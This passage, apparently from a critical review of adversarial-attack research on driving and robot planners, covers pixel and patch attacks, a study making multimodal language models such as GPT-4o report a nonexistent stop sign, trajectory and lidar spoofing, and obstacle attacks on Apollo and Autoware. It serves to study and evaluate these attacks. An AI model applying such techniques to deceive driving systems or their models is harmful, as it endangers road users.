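The two attacks also cause different kinds of failure. The pixel attack raised GTRS-Aug's off-road rate from 0.4% to 47.9%, while the patch raised it only to 1.5%. DiffusionDrive left the road slightly less often with the patch than without it. A plausible reason is that a pattern on the car ahead can change how the planner responds to that car but has little influence on its estimate of where the road's edge is. The patch also made DiffusionDrive follow too closely, raising the share of scenes with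 an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

The paper also reports a single driving log in which the patch looks more dangerous. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and GTRS-Dense's rose from 8.3% to 33.3%. Every collision rate for this log is a multiple of one twelfth, so the log probably contains 12 usable scenes. If so, DiffusionDrive went from two collisions to four, and GTRS-Dense from one to four. A random patch took DiffusionDrive from two to three, although the paper's text describes the collision rates under random patches as unchanged. These numbers are too small to support an estimate, so the log is only an illustration.

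### A success rate that counts any fall in score

Bouzidi and colleagues report a 100% success rate for their pixel attack on all four planners. They count an attack as successful if the driving score falls at all below its value without the attack, so a drop from 0.93 to 0.92 counts as much as a crash.

The paper describes the success rate as a share of driving scenarios, but the reported figures suggest it is a share of whole logs. Every success rate in the main pixel results is a multiple of 1/70, and every one in the main patch results is a multiple of 1/67. A count over the thousands of test scenes would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. In the results for the single log, every success rate is either 0% or 100%, as it must be if the log is the unit. The counts of 70 and 67 don't quite match the paper's own description, which implies 68 logs (half of 136). If the rate is counted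 over logs, a rate of 100% would mean that the average score fell in all 70 logs, not necessarily that the attack worked in every scene.

Ineffective attacks rate highly on a measure like this. If a harmless change moves scores up or down at random, the average will fall in about half of the logs.

| Planner | Random patch "succeeds" | Optimised patch "succeeds" |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8% (30 of 67 logs) | 68.7% (46) |
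| GTRS-DP | 55.2% (37) | 61.2% (41) |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.8% (32) | 50.7% (34) |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.8% (28) | 52.2% (35) |

The optimised patch clearly outperformed the random one only on DiffusionDrive. In the single log, a random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug by lowering its driving score by 0.01%. The feature-distorting pixel attack had a 44.3% success rate against DiffusionDrive, even though the planner's average score rose very slightly.

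The measure can also hide harm. On GTRS-Aug, the optimised patch counted as successful in only two more logs than the random patch, yet it raised the collision rate by 6.5 points. The damage must be concentrated in some of the logs. In about half of all the logs, a patch optimised on those same scenes failed to lower the average score. Collision rates are a better guide to what these attacks can do, but they describe single plans that the car would normally replace moments later.

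### Does one fixed pattern explain the gap?

The paper's explanation is that one patch has to work across many scenes, while the pixel attack uses a new perturbation for each. In a partial test of this in the appendix, Bouzidi and colleagues applied one whole-image perturbation to every frame, under the same pixel limit. This test also produced the GTRS-DP comparison in the previous section. Its success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that it used about ten logs.

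If the patch were weak mainly because it had to use a single pattern, this fixed perturbation should have been nearly as weak. The next table shows the rise in collisions from each fixed attack as a share of the rise from the per-frame pixel attack on the corresponding set of logs.

| Planner | Fixed whole-image perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 78% | 33% |
| GTRS-DP | 76% | 3% |
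| GTRS-Aug | 72% | 18% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16% | 12% |

On three of the planners, the attack lost about a quarter of its effect when it used one perturbation for every frame, and between two thirds and nearly all of it when it used a patch. Something other than fixing the perturbation must account for most of the gap on those planners. On GTRS-Dense, fixing the perturbation removed 84% of the effect, so the paper's explanation could account for nearly all of the gap. Small differences between the columns mean little because the columns use different logs and the patch's scenes were filtered, but the difference between 76% and 3% is large.

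The patches' small area is the obvious possible explanation, since most of them fall below the linear model's break-even size of about 6% of the image. Their position could matter as much, because a patch can't alter the lane markings or the road edge. The patches also had to work under random geometric distortions during the search, which the whole-image perturbation didn't have to do.

The patch attack may also have been weaker because the patch was optimised too briefly, which is not a physical constraint. The pixel attack took 20 steps for every image. By default, the patch got one update per pass through a log, for a total of 10 to 20 updates. Each update moves a pixel by roughly the optimiser's learning rate, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 depending on the planner. At a rate of 0.01, 20 updates can shift a pixel by only about a fifth of the range from black to white, so the finished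 patch would still be mostly the random noise it started from. The paper doesn't list the rate used for each planner. A patch optimised this briefly may be much weaker than the best patch of the same size.

The published patches were trained and scored on the same scenes, so the results overstate how well they would work on a new drive. The results also understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the search was short. Without a longer search and held-out drives, we can't tell which error is larger.

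### Image filters and transfer to other planners

Blur, colour shifts and sensor noise distort a printed pattern before it reaches the planner. The appendix tests three filters with loosely similar effects as defences against the pixel attack: random colour changes, smoothing and added noise. Each filter altered the attacked images before the planner received them.

Smoothing cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44.3% to 27.2%. The filters did almost nothing for GTRS-DP, whose rate stayed between 53% and 55%, and little for GTRS-Aug. GTRS-Dense got slightly worse with each filter. Filtering itself may have caused part of that, but Bouzidi and colleagues don't report how the planners drive on filtered clean images. This was also an easy test for a defence, because the attack didn't account for the filters when computing its perturbations. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that it would be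 better to intervene after the planner, with a geometric safety check.

Some perturbations survive smoothing and noise without having been designed to, which is evidence against expecting a camera's imperfections to remove an attack. But a filter acts on an image that already contains the exact perturbation, whereas in a physical attack a printer and a camera have to reproduce it first.

The attack weakened far more when the attacker lacked knowledge of the target planner. In the transfer test, the researchers optimised a fixed whole-image perturbation on one planner and applied it to the others. They report almost no effect between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, though their table covers only transfers within the GTRS family, where the effect was small. A perturbation made for GTRS-DP raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense from 6.3% to 10.1%, and one made for GTRS-Dense raised that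 of GTRS-DP from 5.1% to 11.4%. If this test used the same 79 scenes as the earlier ones, those rises amount to three and five extra collisions.

The GTRS planners share an image encoder and process camera images in the same way, which probably explains why any attacks transferred. DiffusionDrive uses a different encoder and a lower resolution. Such differences may be a bigger obstacle than having to print the attack for an attacker without the weights. The transfer test did not include patches, so the study doesn't show how well a patch would work against an unknown planner.

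### A patch attack on multimodal language models

Attacks can transfer much better between multimodal language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Some experimental driving systems use these models to describe a scene or suggest a manoeuvre. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve general-purpose models of this kind from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using driving photographs. They left out models built for driving, on the grounds that these work only in narrow scenarios or on specific datasets.

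The aim was to make each model report a stop sign that wasn't there. The attack had no access to the target models, so it optimised the patch on three publicly available image encoders to make the altered photograph's features resemble those of a picture of a stop sign. GPT-4o chose where to put the patch by looking for a surface that could carry an advertisement, such as the side of a parked vehicle. The patch covered about 1% of the photograph.

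In the main tests, the attack made a new patch for each of 992 photographs, and each patch could change the pixels beneath it by at most 16 levels out of 255. This is a digital attack confined to a small area. A printed sticker replaces the surface beneath it, so that limit doesn't apply, and the sticker can't change from one photograph to the next.

With these patches, the share of answers that counted as successes ranged from 10.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% for GPT-4o. The rate was zero for unaltered photographs and mostly below 3% for two older patch attacks. An ineffective patch can't score highly here, as it could in *Off the Rails*, because the model's answer has to be close to a particular false object.

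GPT-4o judged how closely each answer matched the target description, with 0.5 as the pass mark. In a second test, the models had to choose between braking, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going straight on, and give a reason. Guo and colleagues write that this planning test counts only answers in which the model acts because of the false sign, but the criterion is looser than that. The judge's instructions award 0.7, the pass mark for this test, to an answer that mentions a stop sign in a traffic context, even if it doesn't say that the vehicle stopped.

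Some of the planning successes, which ranged from 10.3% to 38.5%, may therefore be answers that mention the sign without braking for it. For most models, the planning rate is within a few points of the rate in the first test. That is consistent with this possibility, but also with a simpler explanation, that a model that identifies a stop sign nearly always chooses to brake. Either way, the tests show only a component-level effect on a sentence or a multiple-choice answer, and involve no trajectory or car.

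Guo and colleagues also ran a small test with printed patches in ten scenes on residential and ordinary roads. They optimised the patches with penalties for colours that don't print well, and allowed for changes in angle, distance and brightness. They printed the patches, placed them in the scenes and photographed them with a phone. The table gives the number of the ten scenes in which the attack worked.

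| Model | Patch added digitally | Patch printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 |

Successes fell from 15 to 8 across the four models. For FOA-Attack, the strongest older method tested, they fell from 8 to 2. This is a fairer comparison of digital and physical attacks than the pixel and patch comparison above, because the scenes, models and goal stay the same. The drop is consistent, but ten scenes are far too few to estimate its size reliably. All of the tests used still photographs, and no vehicle came near the patches. The later conference paper by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), also titled *PhysPatch*, mentions the ten scenes but omits these counts.

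As with GTRS-Aug, the strength of the change had only a modest effect. On a sample of 100 photographs, raising the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 64 levels increased the success rate on GPT-4o from 36% to 41%. Enlarging the patch from 120 to 150 pixels on a side, which gives it 56% more area, increased the success rate from 36% to 42%.

At least one defence that searches the image for patches did better than general filters. That defence, PAD, cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 40.3% to 16.8%, while image compression cut it only to 33.9%. The attack was not designed to evade either defence.

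As with the bag over the stop sign, an attacker could do something simpler, such as holding up a real sign or a board with written instructions, which some of these models may obey. An optimised patch is better only if people nearby must not notice it, but the faint patches used in the main tests would be the hardest to print accurately.

### A perturbed goal image for a robot planner

Other planners don't choose from a fixed list at all. LeWorldModel, a planner for simulated robot tasks, receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions that would bring it about. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of 192 numbers. A second network predicts how those numbers would change under a sequence of actions $a$, and the planner picks the sequence that minimises

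$$C(a) = \|\hat{z}(a) - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{z}(a)$ is the predicted end state and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the encoded goal.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) changed pixel values in the goal image by at most 4 levels out of 255 so that the encoder placed an object in a different position. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position, the attack reduced success from 87% to 32% across 300 episodes. Random noise of twice the size did not reduce success. The pixel tests in *Off the Rails* lack this control. Altering the live camera images instead of the goal image reduced success by about as much.

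The attack worked even though this planner replans as new images arrive. The goal image stays the same for the whole task, so a single perturbation has to work on only one image. LeWorldModel's built-in check for surprising images doesn't catch the attack, because it compares camera images with the model's predictions and the model never predicts the goal.

The result is purely digital, and every task ran in simulation. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and the ability to edit an image on its way into the system. The four driving planners take no goal image, so this weakness has no direct counterpart in them.

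## Attacks by vehicles that must obey the laws of motion

An attacker can mislead a driving system by driving another car in a carefully chosen way, without printing a pattern or editing an image. Most driving systems forecast where nearby vehicles will go, mainly from where each vehicle has been over the past few seconds. If the attacker's car changes speed slightly and drifts a little within its lane, the victim's prediction model may forecast a lane change, and the victim's planner may brake hard even though the attacker's car stays in its lane.

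The physical constraints on this attack are easier to write down than those on a patch. Several studies have run it with and without limits on the car's motion, so we can estimate how much those limits weaken the attack.

### The bicycle model

Researchers usually describe a car's possible motions with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. The car has a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\theta$ and a speed $v$. The driver controls the acceleration $a$ and, through the steering wheel, the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the turning radius. In the version that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use, the speed and heading change as follows over a time step $\Delta t$, with a prime marking each new value:

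$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t$$

The car then travels a distance of $v'\Delta t$ in the direction of its new heading:

$$x' = x + v'\,\Delta t\,\cos\theta', \qquad y' = y + v'\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta'$$

The motion model turns control actions into a path. Running it in reverse gives the acceleration and curvature that a given path requires, which can then be compared with what a car can do. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) puts the maximum acceleration of a top sports car at around 10 m/s². Schumann and colleagues cap curvature at 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a minimum turning radius of 5 metres.

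These limits are loose because the bicycle model ignores tyre grip, so a path that satisfies them may still be impossible to drive. A car taking a turn with a 5-metre radius at 10 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa = 20$ m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, and would skid long before reaching that.

### Half a metre at two sampling rates

A prediction model receives a car's positions at fixed intervals, and the length of the interval strongly affects whether an altered path looks drivable. One example is a car going straight at a steady 10 m/s, with one of its recorded positions moved forward by half a metre.

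| | 10 samples a second | 2 samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions (m) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Altered positions (m) | 0, 1, 2.5, 3, 4 | 0, 5, 10.5, 15, 20 |
| Implied speeds (m/s) | 10, 15, 5, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Implied accelerations (m/s²) | +50, −100, +50 | +2, −4, +2 |

Moving one point by $\delta$ changes the implied acceleration there by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$. Moving a point half a metre along the path requires braking at ten times the acceleration of gravity at 10 samples a second, but only firm, ordinary braking at 2 samples a second. Moving it half a metre sideways implies a turning radius of about 1.2 metres at the faster rate and 25 metres at the slower one.

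The check misses some impossible driving at the slower rate of 2 samples a second. The acceleration calculated from three positions is an average over the time between them, so the car's peak acceleration must be at least that high and may be much higher. A path that fails the check is therefore impossible if the positions are accurate. But faster sampling can make normal driving look impossible, because a 5-centimetre measurement error at 10 samples a second makes a car appear to accelerate at 10 m/s².

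### Limits taken from traffic data

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe their attack as the first of its kind on self-driving cars to account for real-world constraints. They tested three prediction models on three sets of recorded traffic, two sampled twice a second and one five times a second. The attack moved each recorded position by at most 1 metre, which kept the vehicle roughly within its lane. It also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of their averages in the data.

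The attacks increased the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast shifted by more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane, in the direction the attacker intended. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold because a larger shift would probably change how the victim vehicle drives.

These figures are for attacks on a single forecast, but a driving system makes a new one several times a second. On one dataset, the share of attacks above the threshold fell from 54% to 22% when one path had to distort every forecast over three seconds. Each position on the path appears in several forecasts, so the attacker must again make one perturbation work for many frames, which weakens the attack.

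Knowing the model's weights hardly helped the attacker, since an attack that used only the model's outputs did about as well as one that used its gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space, because on that dataset the attacker chooses six positions, or twelve numbers, whereas a camera image contains more than a million pixels.

In one example, shifting the path of a car in the next lane by up to half a metre made it appear to be moving into the victim's lane. Under the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, the victim would have had to brake at 12 m/s². Few road cars can brake that hard, so the victim would probably brake as hard as it could.

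### AdvDO and the quality of the search

Cao and colleagues objected that traffic statistics are too coarse to serve as vehicle limits. They noted that the largest acceleration in nuScenes, a widely used set of urban driving recordings, is more than 20 m/s², twice what a sports car can manage. Zhang and colleagues had set their limits using three standard deviations instead of the maximum, but they had limited sideways acceleration without limiting curvature, which allows a car at walking pace to turn almost on the spot. When Cao and colleagues reran the earlier attack, between 9% and 14% of its paths exceeded the curvature limit of a real car.

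AdvDO reconstructs a smooth, drivable path through the car's sparse recorded positions. It then changes the car's acceleration and the path's curvature instead of the positions themselves, and calculates the new path with the bicycle model. Because this model is differentiable, the attacker can compute how a small change in steering would alter the forecast and use projected gradient descent to search for an attack.

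The table gives the average prediction error in metres for two models that also receive a map. The "search attack" is the method of Zhang and colleagues.

| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Search attack, limits from traffic data | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Search attack, limits of a real car | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO, current position and motion fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 |
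| AdvDO, current position and motion free | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Under realistic limits, the search attack lost about 90% of its effect. AdvDO stayed within the same kind of limits and did more damage than the search attack had done without them, so testing only the search attack would overstate how much physics protects the victim. The search attack probably did so badly under the limits because it shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one point breaks a limit. AdvDO had one advantage, because it penalised large departures from the recorded path instead of forbidding them. Even so, its paths were closer to the originals than those of the search attack on most of the similarity measures that Cao and colleagues report.

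The last two rows raise a different concern. Both studies measure error against what the car did next in the recording. If the attack leaves the car with a different speed or heading at the moment of the forecast, the recorded future may no longer match what the car would do. For example, a car that stays 0.5 m/s faster than in the recording will be, on average, 1.6 metres ahead of its recorded positions over the next six seconds. A perfect forecast of that motion would be scored as a 1.6-metre error, about as large as the rise in error that AdvDO achieved.

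Holding the car's current state fixed removes this problem because the car can still follow its recorded future path. The attack then increases error by about a quarter as much as before on AgentFormer and 45% as much on Trajectron++. Cao and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that prediction models rely heavily on the latest state. They may be right, but some of the difference could come from the metric counting correct forecasts as errors.

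They also connected the attacked forecasts to two planners and counted failures in 150 scenes.

| Planner and outcome | One six-second plan | New plan every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner, collisions | 26 | 12 |
| Optimising planner, collisions | 10 | 7 |
| Optimising planner, left the road | 43 | 23 |

Frequent replanning prevented between a third and a half of the failures. The paper gives no figures for the same planners without an attack, so we don't know how many of the remaining failures the attack caused. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react. In one example, the victim stopped and a car hit it from behind, though a human driver might have braked.

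Attacks on forecasts seem to transfer between models more readily than the pixel attacks on planners. AdvDO's paths kept at least 77% of their effect when transferred between versions of the same model with and without a map, though this is an easy test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of transferred paths raised the error on the new model, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Paths designed for the other two models produced errors on Trajectron++ only about 16% as large as on the models they were designed for.

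### Holding the attacker to a possible future

Schumann and colleagues directly address the problem that altering a vehicle's approach can also change what it does next. In their example, a driver plans to turn left across the path of an oncoming self-driving car and wants the car to forecast that the turn won't happen. If the altered approach leaves the driver unable to turn, the forecast is correct and the attack has failed, even though the usual metric would count it as a success.

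The data came from a driving simulator in which 16 people made 1,024 left turns in front of or behind an oncoming automated car. Trajectron++ received 1.2 seconds of each driver's path, sampled 10 times a second, and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. It made each prediction at the last moment when the automated car could still stop before the intersection.

The attack recovers the driver's control actions from the recorded path and changes the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The bicycle model then produces the new path. The attack repeats this process 100 times using projected gradient descent. One version also keeps the car's future path within 0.9 metres of the recorded one, so that the driver still makes the same turn within the lane.

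The next table shows the results of attacks that tried to maximise the average prediction error.

| Attack | Average error (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Mean curvature (per m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Positions changed directly | 4.045 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| Search attack | 3.073 | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| Control actions changed | 1.030 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Control actions changed, future path constrained | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

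The attack on positions required an average acceleration of more than five times gravity and turns with a radius of about 5 centimetres. The search attack was barely more realistic. Schumann and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their dataset includes several collisions, and the violent motion in them loosened the limits based on the data.

When the attack changed control actions instead of positions, the rise in error was 77% smaller. The maximum deviation from the original path averaged 0.84 metres, compared with 0.77 metres when the attack changed positions, so smaller deviations don't explain why the attack was weaker.

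The drop from 1.030 to 0.250 metres overstates how much the constraints limit an attacker. With the future constrained, the search moved the observed path by at most 0.15 metres on average, although the rules allowed 0.9. Under the same constraints, an attack that aimed at the final position instead produced an average error of 0.581 metres, so the first search had missed a much stronger attack. Even at 0.581 metres, only about 12% of the rise in error from the attack on positions remains.

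### Large errors and predicted collisions

A large prediction error doesn't necessarily endanger the automated car. In the left-turn data, 1.5% of Trajectron++'s forecasts for the unaltered paths showed a collision with that car. The attack on positions that raised the average error to 4 metres cut that figure to 0.7%, because it moved most of the forecasts away from the car. Attacks designed to create false collisions raised it only to about 2%, with or without motion limits. So none of the attacks would have caused much unnecessary braking in this scenario.

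Schumann and colleagues also propose the opposite attack, in which the car is on a collision course but the model forecasts a normal turn. The motion limits made almost no difference to this attack. The attacker's path hit the victim in 73.6% of cases when the attack changed positions and in 72.3% when it changed control actions.

They conclude that the model is easy to deceive, but the 72% may mostly measure how often a turning car can reach an oncoming one within 1.2 seconds. In the version with motion limits, the observed approach differed from the recording by at most 7 centimetres on average, and the model forecast the recorded turn almost as accurately as before. The attacker approached normally and then steered into the other car. To show that the altered approach mattered, the study needed a comparison with drivers who approached exactly as recorded and then swerved. The automated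 car also kept to its recorded path, so the collisions are overlapping paths, not crashes that a planner failed to prevent.

A driver who is willing to crash can do this without any computation, and a human victim would have just as little time to react.

### How much damage came from impossible driving?

Schumann and colleagues suggest that the damage reported in earlier work comes more from inputs that no car could produce than from weaknesses in the prediction models. Their results support this, since more than three quarters of the error disappeared once the paths had to be drivable. But their data has 10 samples a second, while most of the earlier results come from data with 2. Their attack on positions moved each point by about 0.2 metres on average. Moving only one point that far changes the implied acceleration by 40 m/s² at 10 samples a second and by 1.6 m/s² at 2.

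The best evidence at 2 samples a second is from AdvDO, which raised prediction errors by 70% to 85% while staying within the vehicle limits. Impossible driving can't explain that increase, but part of it could come from comparing forecasts with a future that the attack may have changed. Nobody has measured how large that part is. Both problems could help explain Zhang and colleagues' results.

### Can anyone drive the computed path?

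Lou, Zhu and colleagues argue in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) that a driver can't follow a precomputed path precisely, and that such paths assume the victim will travel at a particular speed. Yu, Han and colleagues make the same point about precision in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*.

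Zhang and colleagues raised prediction errors by 86% even when no position could move more than 0.2 metres, a distance a driver could easily stray by accident. They suggest that software could steer the attacking car. None of the studies that attack through a moving car's path tested the attack on a road.

However, inaccurate driving wouldn't necessarily defeat the attack. If a forecast responds roughly linearly to small changes in the path, random steering errors are as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, and the average effect stays about the same. With only a dozen numbers involved, the result of any single attempt would be hard to predict. Real cars and drivers also smooth out rapid changes, which is a bigger problem for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that their adversarial paths often change acceleration, and a driver would tend to lose those changes.

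The dependence on the victim's speed may matter less. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all other vehicles from the recordings, the errors under attack stayed about the same, so the result depends mostly on how the attacker's car moves.

### Making a parked car seem to move

Lou and colleagues leave the attacker's car parked at the roadside, so the attack requires no driving. They place small objects around the car to distort the position and heading that the victim's lidar-based detector estimates for it. The tracking software then records the parked car as moving, the prediction model forecasts that it will pull out, and the planner reacts.

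The attack is designed around the fact that the latest position strongly affects the predicted path. When Lou and colleagues attacked only the oldest of five inputs to Trajectron++, the predicted path of the parked car stayed an average of 6.1 metres from the victim's planned path, close to the normal 6.3. Attacking only the newest input reduced the gap to 2.7 metres. They could therefore focus the attack on one point along the victim's route, and they used expectation over transformations to make it work at different speeds.

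On 100 nuScenes scenes with simulated objects, the reported "collision rate" was as high as 63%. A "collision" here means that the parked car's predicted path crosses the victim's planned path; no vehicles actually collide. A more informative result is that, with a smaller search budget, more than half of 400 plans changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

They then drove a real car with a lidar past a parked Tesla that had two A3-sized pieces of cardboard on tripods beside it. A trial counted as a success if the victim's plan moved by more than 1 metre on average.

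| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Computed positions, victim at about 5 or 10 km/h | 18 of 20 |
| Random positions | 0 of 10 |
| Boards moved 0.1 m from the computed positions | 3 of 5 |
| Boards moved 0.3 m | 1 of 5 |
| Victim's path shifted 1 m left or right | 5 of 10 |

The random placements show that the effect depends on where the boards are, not just on clutter around the car. The attack still requires accuracy to about 10 centimetres, but a stationary board is much easier to position than a moving car. The victim car's path is harder to control, and a 1-metre change in it cut the success rate roughly in half.

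The trials used real sensor data, but the planner processed it afterwards, so the test car never braked in response to the attack. The speeds were also close to walking and jogging pace. Lou and colleagues note that the effect fades once the victim has passed the chosen point, and at these speeds a brief false alarm would do little harm. The trials don't show what would happen at 50 km/h, when the lidar would record fewer frames on the approach.

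The parked car doesn't move, but its perceived path can still break the laws of motion. Its heading sometimes appears to reverse from one frame to the next. Lou and colleagues checked for turns that the bicycle model rules out and flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes. Correcting the suspicious readings cut the rate of crossing paths from 40% to 25%. Their check was lenient because their steering limit allows a turning radius of 1.6 metres, much tighter than the 5 metres that Schumann and colleagues allow. A stricter limit would probably catch more attacks, though it might also flag more ordinary detector errors.

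Yu and colleagues extended the method to mislead several forecasts in a row. They ran both methods on 50 nuScenes scenes with simulated objects. The predicted and planned paths overlapped in 64% of cases with the new method and 42% with the earlier one. Averaged over four successive forecasts, the rates were 53% and 26%. With 50 scenes, the sampling error on each single-forecast rate is about 7 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The improvement didn't carry over to AgentFormer, a prediction model that neither attack had used in its search. There the new method caused overlaps in 26% of cases and the earlier one in 28%.

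## Attacks on classical planners through obstacles and perception errors

An attacker who puts a cardboard box at the roadside doesn't have to worry about printing, glare or viewpoint. The box looks like a box from any distance and angle, and the attack works even when the sensors report it correctly, because the planner responds badly to the box itself. Most of the physical constraints that weaken an adversarial patch therefore have very little effect on this attack.

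Classical planners follow hand-written rules or solve an explicit mathematical problem instead of learning from driving data. Much of the research on attacking them uses drones and robot arms.

### How classical planners choose a path

A rule-based planner checks conditions, such as whether the gap between two obstacles is wider than the car. Many of these conditions have fixed thresholds, so moving an obstacle by a centimetre can change the decision from driving to stopping.

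A search-based planner divides the map into cells and looks for the cheapest route through them. The best-known method, A\*, always explores next the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching the cell and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. If the estimate is never too high, A\* finds the cheapest route on the map. An extra obstacle only takes routes away, so it can make the best remaining route longer but never shorter.

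An optimisation-based planner starts with a rough trajectory $x$ and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce a cost. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write this cost as

$$J(x) = w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a).$$

The first term penalises jerky motion, and the second penalises passing too close to obstacles at positions $a$. The weights $w_d$ and $w_c$ balance the two terms. An attacker who moves an obstacle changes the function that the planner minimises. The planner may then return a bad trajectory that no small adjustment improves, even though a safe one exists.

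Robot arms often use sampling-based planners, which try random arm positions and link those that the arm can move between without hitting anything. These planners generally can't prove that no path exists, so they stop searching when they reach a time limit.

### Needless stops in Apollo and Autoware

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for excessive caution in the rule-based planners of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Because stopping is sometimes correct, such as when a box is in the car's lane, they wrote planning invariants to define when it is a mistake. Each invariant states what the planner must do in a given situation if nearby objects meet certain conditions. For example, a car following a lane must keep going if every stationary object is completely outside the lane and no vehicle or pedestrian is heading into it. The invariants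 cover eight situations and are based on common driving norms.

The testing tool PlanFuzz adds objects that meet the conditions and checks whether the planner gives up the manoeuvre anyway. It keeps the arrangements that bring the planner closest to that decision, varies them and tries again. PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Perception errors can't explain any of them, because the tool gives the planner each object's true position, size and type.

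| Situation | System | What triggers the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicle moving outside the lane | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | Vehicle following behind | Car never changes lane |
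| Passing a blocked lane (two flaws) | Apollo | Objects beyond the blockage, or off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic light | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic light | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

The first flaw comes from a simple calculation. Apollo 5.0 kept a fixed margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary obstacle and assumed a car 2.11 metres wide. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, which Wan and colleagues give as the urban minimum, objects just outside both edges leave

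$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres},$$

so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. By the same arithmetic, a lane wider than 2.91 metres is safe from this flaw. Autoware kept a margin of 1.2 metres, which exposed it in lanes up to 4.35 metres wide.

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to overly cautious margins or rules and the other to a probable programming error. Those eight are hard to fix because a smaller margin would prevent some needless stops but might bring the car too close to a real hazard. The seven Apollo flaws appeared in versions 3.0 and 5.0 and were still present in 6.0, the latest at the time.

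The paper reports no false positives, meaning that the planner broke an invariant in every case. Whether each stop was unreasonable is partly a matter of judgement, since a human driver might also wait for a pedestrian standing beside a crossing, at least for a while.

Wan and colleagues tested three of the attacks on the whole system in a simulator. In one, the Autoware car stopped about 10 metres before two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, then ran the recorded lidar data through Autoware. It decided to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, although the car never acted on the decision.

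### Detours for a mobile robot

Attacks on search-based planners usually make the trip longer. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker one obstacle, too small to block every route. Their software tried the obstacle at each point along the planned path and chose the position that lengthened the route most.

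In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the obstacle delayed the robot by an average of 17.8 seconds, or 36%. The next table shows the results for a real four-legged robot on three small maps, with three runs per map with the attack and three without it.

| Map | Mean delay (seconds) | Mean delay (%) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.07 | 86.1 | 100% |
| Turn | 0.23 | 1.8 | 100% |
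| T-shaped wall | 1.57 | 9.7 | 100% |

The 32% overall delay on the real robot comes mostly from the tunnel, where the only alternative was a long detour. The success rate doesn't reflect how much the delays vary, because it counts a quarter-second delay the same as a ten-second one.

In these trials, malicious software wrote a fake obstacle into the robot's cost map, the grid that A\* searches, so the attacker needed access to the robot's software. A real object in the same place should also force a detour, but the delay could differ because the robot might not detect the object until it was close and then have to turn back.

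### A pursuer that makes the optimisation harder

Vemprala and Kapoor put the attacker's robot in the victim's path. They tested two planners designed for small drones in a simulation that did not fully model how a drone flies. The attacking robot could not move faster than the victim, but it had access to the map and the victim's position.

They aimed to make the cost function ill-conditioned, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others. The condition number measures this as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest:

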